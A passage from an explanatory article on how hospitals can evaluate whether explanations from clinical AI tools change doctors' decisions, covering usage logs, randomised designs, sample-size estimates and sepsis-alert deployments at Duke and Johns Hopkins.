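During silent running, researchers can't learn how clinicians respond to explanations, but they can inspect the explanations themselves. Suppose the pneumonia software runs silently for a month and produces 300 alerts. A reviewer might find that 40 of the explanations list a temperature from the previous day, a fault that would not show up in tidy research data. The hospital can also estimate how much reading the explanations will add for clinicians. At 20 seconds each, 300 explanations take 100 minutes. A useful next step is to show clinicians the output after they have decided, as the Norwegian team did, because researchers can hear their reactions while limiting the effect on care.

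A small live study such as the SHAKED evaluation can reveal falling use and unexpected risks. It also lets researchers interview the clinicians who stopped opening the explanation, a group that seldom volunteers for experiments about it. But with only two units, any difference in patients' outcomes could come from the staff or the patients rather than the software.

Randomised rollouts can measure effects on patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities to use the electronic record with or without help from a language model (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in less than three months, and experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. This outcome is far more meaningful than agreement with a panel on archived cases. But like the SHAKED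 study, the trial compared a whole tool with no tool.

### What usage logs can show

Once the software is live, it can record every prediction, whether the clinician opened the explanation, how long they kept it open, and what they did next. The review *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* recommends evaluating how often clinicians override interactive explainable systems and how the explanations affect decisions. It also calls for versioned audit logs, which record the software version behind each output. Without the version, researchers cannot tell whether clinicians changed their behaviour or the developer changed the explanation.

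A hospital can quickly learn from its logs that clinicians are not reading explanations. Doctors in the Pavia think-aloud sessions spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart. If a hospital's log shows that most charts are closed after two seconds, few doctors are working through them. A chart that is always on the screen leaves no such record, which is a practical reason to put it behind a button, at least during a study.

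It is harder to learn from a log whether explanations change decisions. Here is an invented month of data from the pneumonia software:

| | Explanation opened | Explanation not opened |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 200 | 800 |
| Overridden by the doctor | 60 (30%) | 80 (10%) |

Doctors probably open an explanation when they already doubt the prediction, and they would have overridden many of those predictions anyway. The log is therefore not enough to conclude that explanations make doctors three times as likely to override the software. It also does not show whether the overrides were right. To find out, researchers have to add each patient's eventual diagnosis, which may come weeks later or from another hospital.

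A more informative log would record the doctor's opinion before the explanation opens. The software could ask the doctor to choose "agree", "disagree" or "unsure", and then store the final decision. If 50 of the 60 doctors who overrode the prediction had already chosen "disagree", the explanation could have prompted at most ten overrides. Answering the question takes time and may make doctors think harder, so it suits a study of a few weeks better than permanent use.

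### Isolating the explanation in a live system

To measure an explanation's effect in practice, a hospital has to give everyone the same predictions and randomise who also gets the explanation. It could randomise by patient, clinician or ward.

Randomising by patient is the most efficient because each doctor works both with and without explanations. But doctors may apply what they learn from one patient's explanation to the next patient. If explanations show them that the model is unreliable on portable X-rays, they will remember this when no explanation is shown, and the comparison will underestimate the value of explanations. Randomising by ward largely avoids this problem but requires many wards, because patients and habits differ between them.

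The analysis should include every patient assigned to the explanation, even if nobody opened it. Comparing only the opened explanations with the control group would bring back the bias in the log data, because doctors choose which ones to open. Including everyone avoids this bias but gives a smaller effect. If doctors open the explanation for 30% of patients and it raises accuracy by three points for those patients, the average benefit across all assigned patients is 0.9 points.

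Such a small benefit is very hard to detect. If *a* is the accuracy without explanations and *d* is the improvement, the number of patients needed in each group for 80% power is roughly

15.7 × *a*(1 − *a*) / *d*²

At 80% accuracy, detecting a three-point benefit requires about 2,800 patients per group, and a 0.9-point benefit about 31,000. These figures ignore the similarity between decisions by the same doctor, so the hospital would usually need more patients if it randomised by doctor or ward. The Kenyan trial, which is large for this field, had fewer than 10,000 patients in total.

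The numbers alone would discourage most hospitals, and there are probably other reasons why such trials are rare. A hospital deciding whether to buy software wants to know if the whole product works, and may be unable to switch off the explanations. A developer who advertises explanations as a safety feature has little to gain from a trial that might find no benefit.

Researchers can run smaller trials if they choose the cases and outcomes carefully. They could randomise only the cases on which the doctor and the software disagree, where an explanation is most likely to matter. They could also measure reading time or the proportion of wrong predictions that doctors override, although they would then have to infer the effect on patients. Ahn's *Impact of an Evidence-Based LLM Diagnostic Decision Support System* describes a Korean trial that randomly assigned doctors with recent emergency experience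 to three groups, one of which had AI support with a rationale. Such a design can isolate the effect of the rationale if another group gets the same advice without it.

### A sepsis alert that depends on nurses

Some hospitals have put opaque models into use mainly by changing how staff work with them. In 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department. The system uses a deep-learning model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic record. Rapid response nurses monitor the results and phone the emergency physician about high-risk patients, and the physician decides on treatment.

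*The Human Body Is a Black Box* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) describes the project. To win clinicians over, the team worked with local staff to define the problem, left decisions to clinicians' professional judgement and kept collecting feedback after the launch, rather than relying on explanations of individual scores. The team also produced a one-page summary of what the model was for, how well it had performed and when not to use it.

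The division of roles deals with several of the problems above. The emergency physician does not have to watch another screen, and someone whose job includes following up alerts sees every one of them. A nurse who phones can discuss the patient's blood pressure and laboratory results, and the physician can ask questions. For a physician deciding whether to start antibiotics, discussing why the patient may need attention is usually more useful than a SHAP chart explaining why the model gave its score.

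In interviews for *Human–Machine Teaming Is Key to AI Adoption* (Henry et al., 2022), clinicians who used another sepsis system, at Johns Hopkins, gave similar accounts. They could come to trust the system without deeply understanding machine learning. Their own experience with it, endorsement by experts, evidence that it worked and a design that left them in control all helped build that trust.

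Developers took part in both accounts, and neither compared versions with and without explanations, so they do not rule out a benefit from explanations. A hospital with a limited budget should still consider other uses for the money. Training staff, testing the alert on the hospital's own patients and paying a nurse to follow up on it can all help patients even when nobody opens the explanations.
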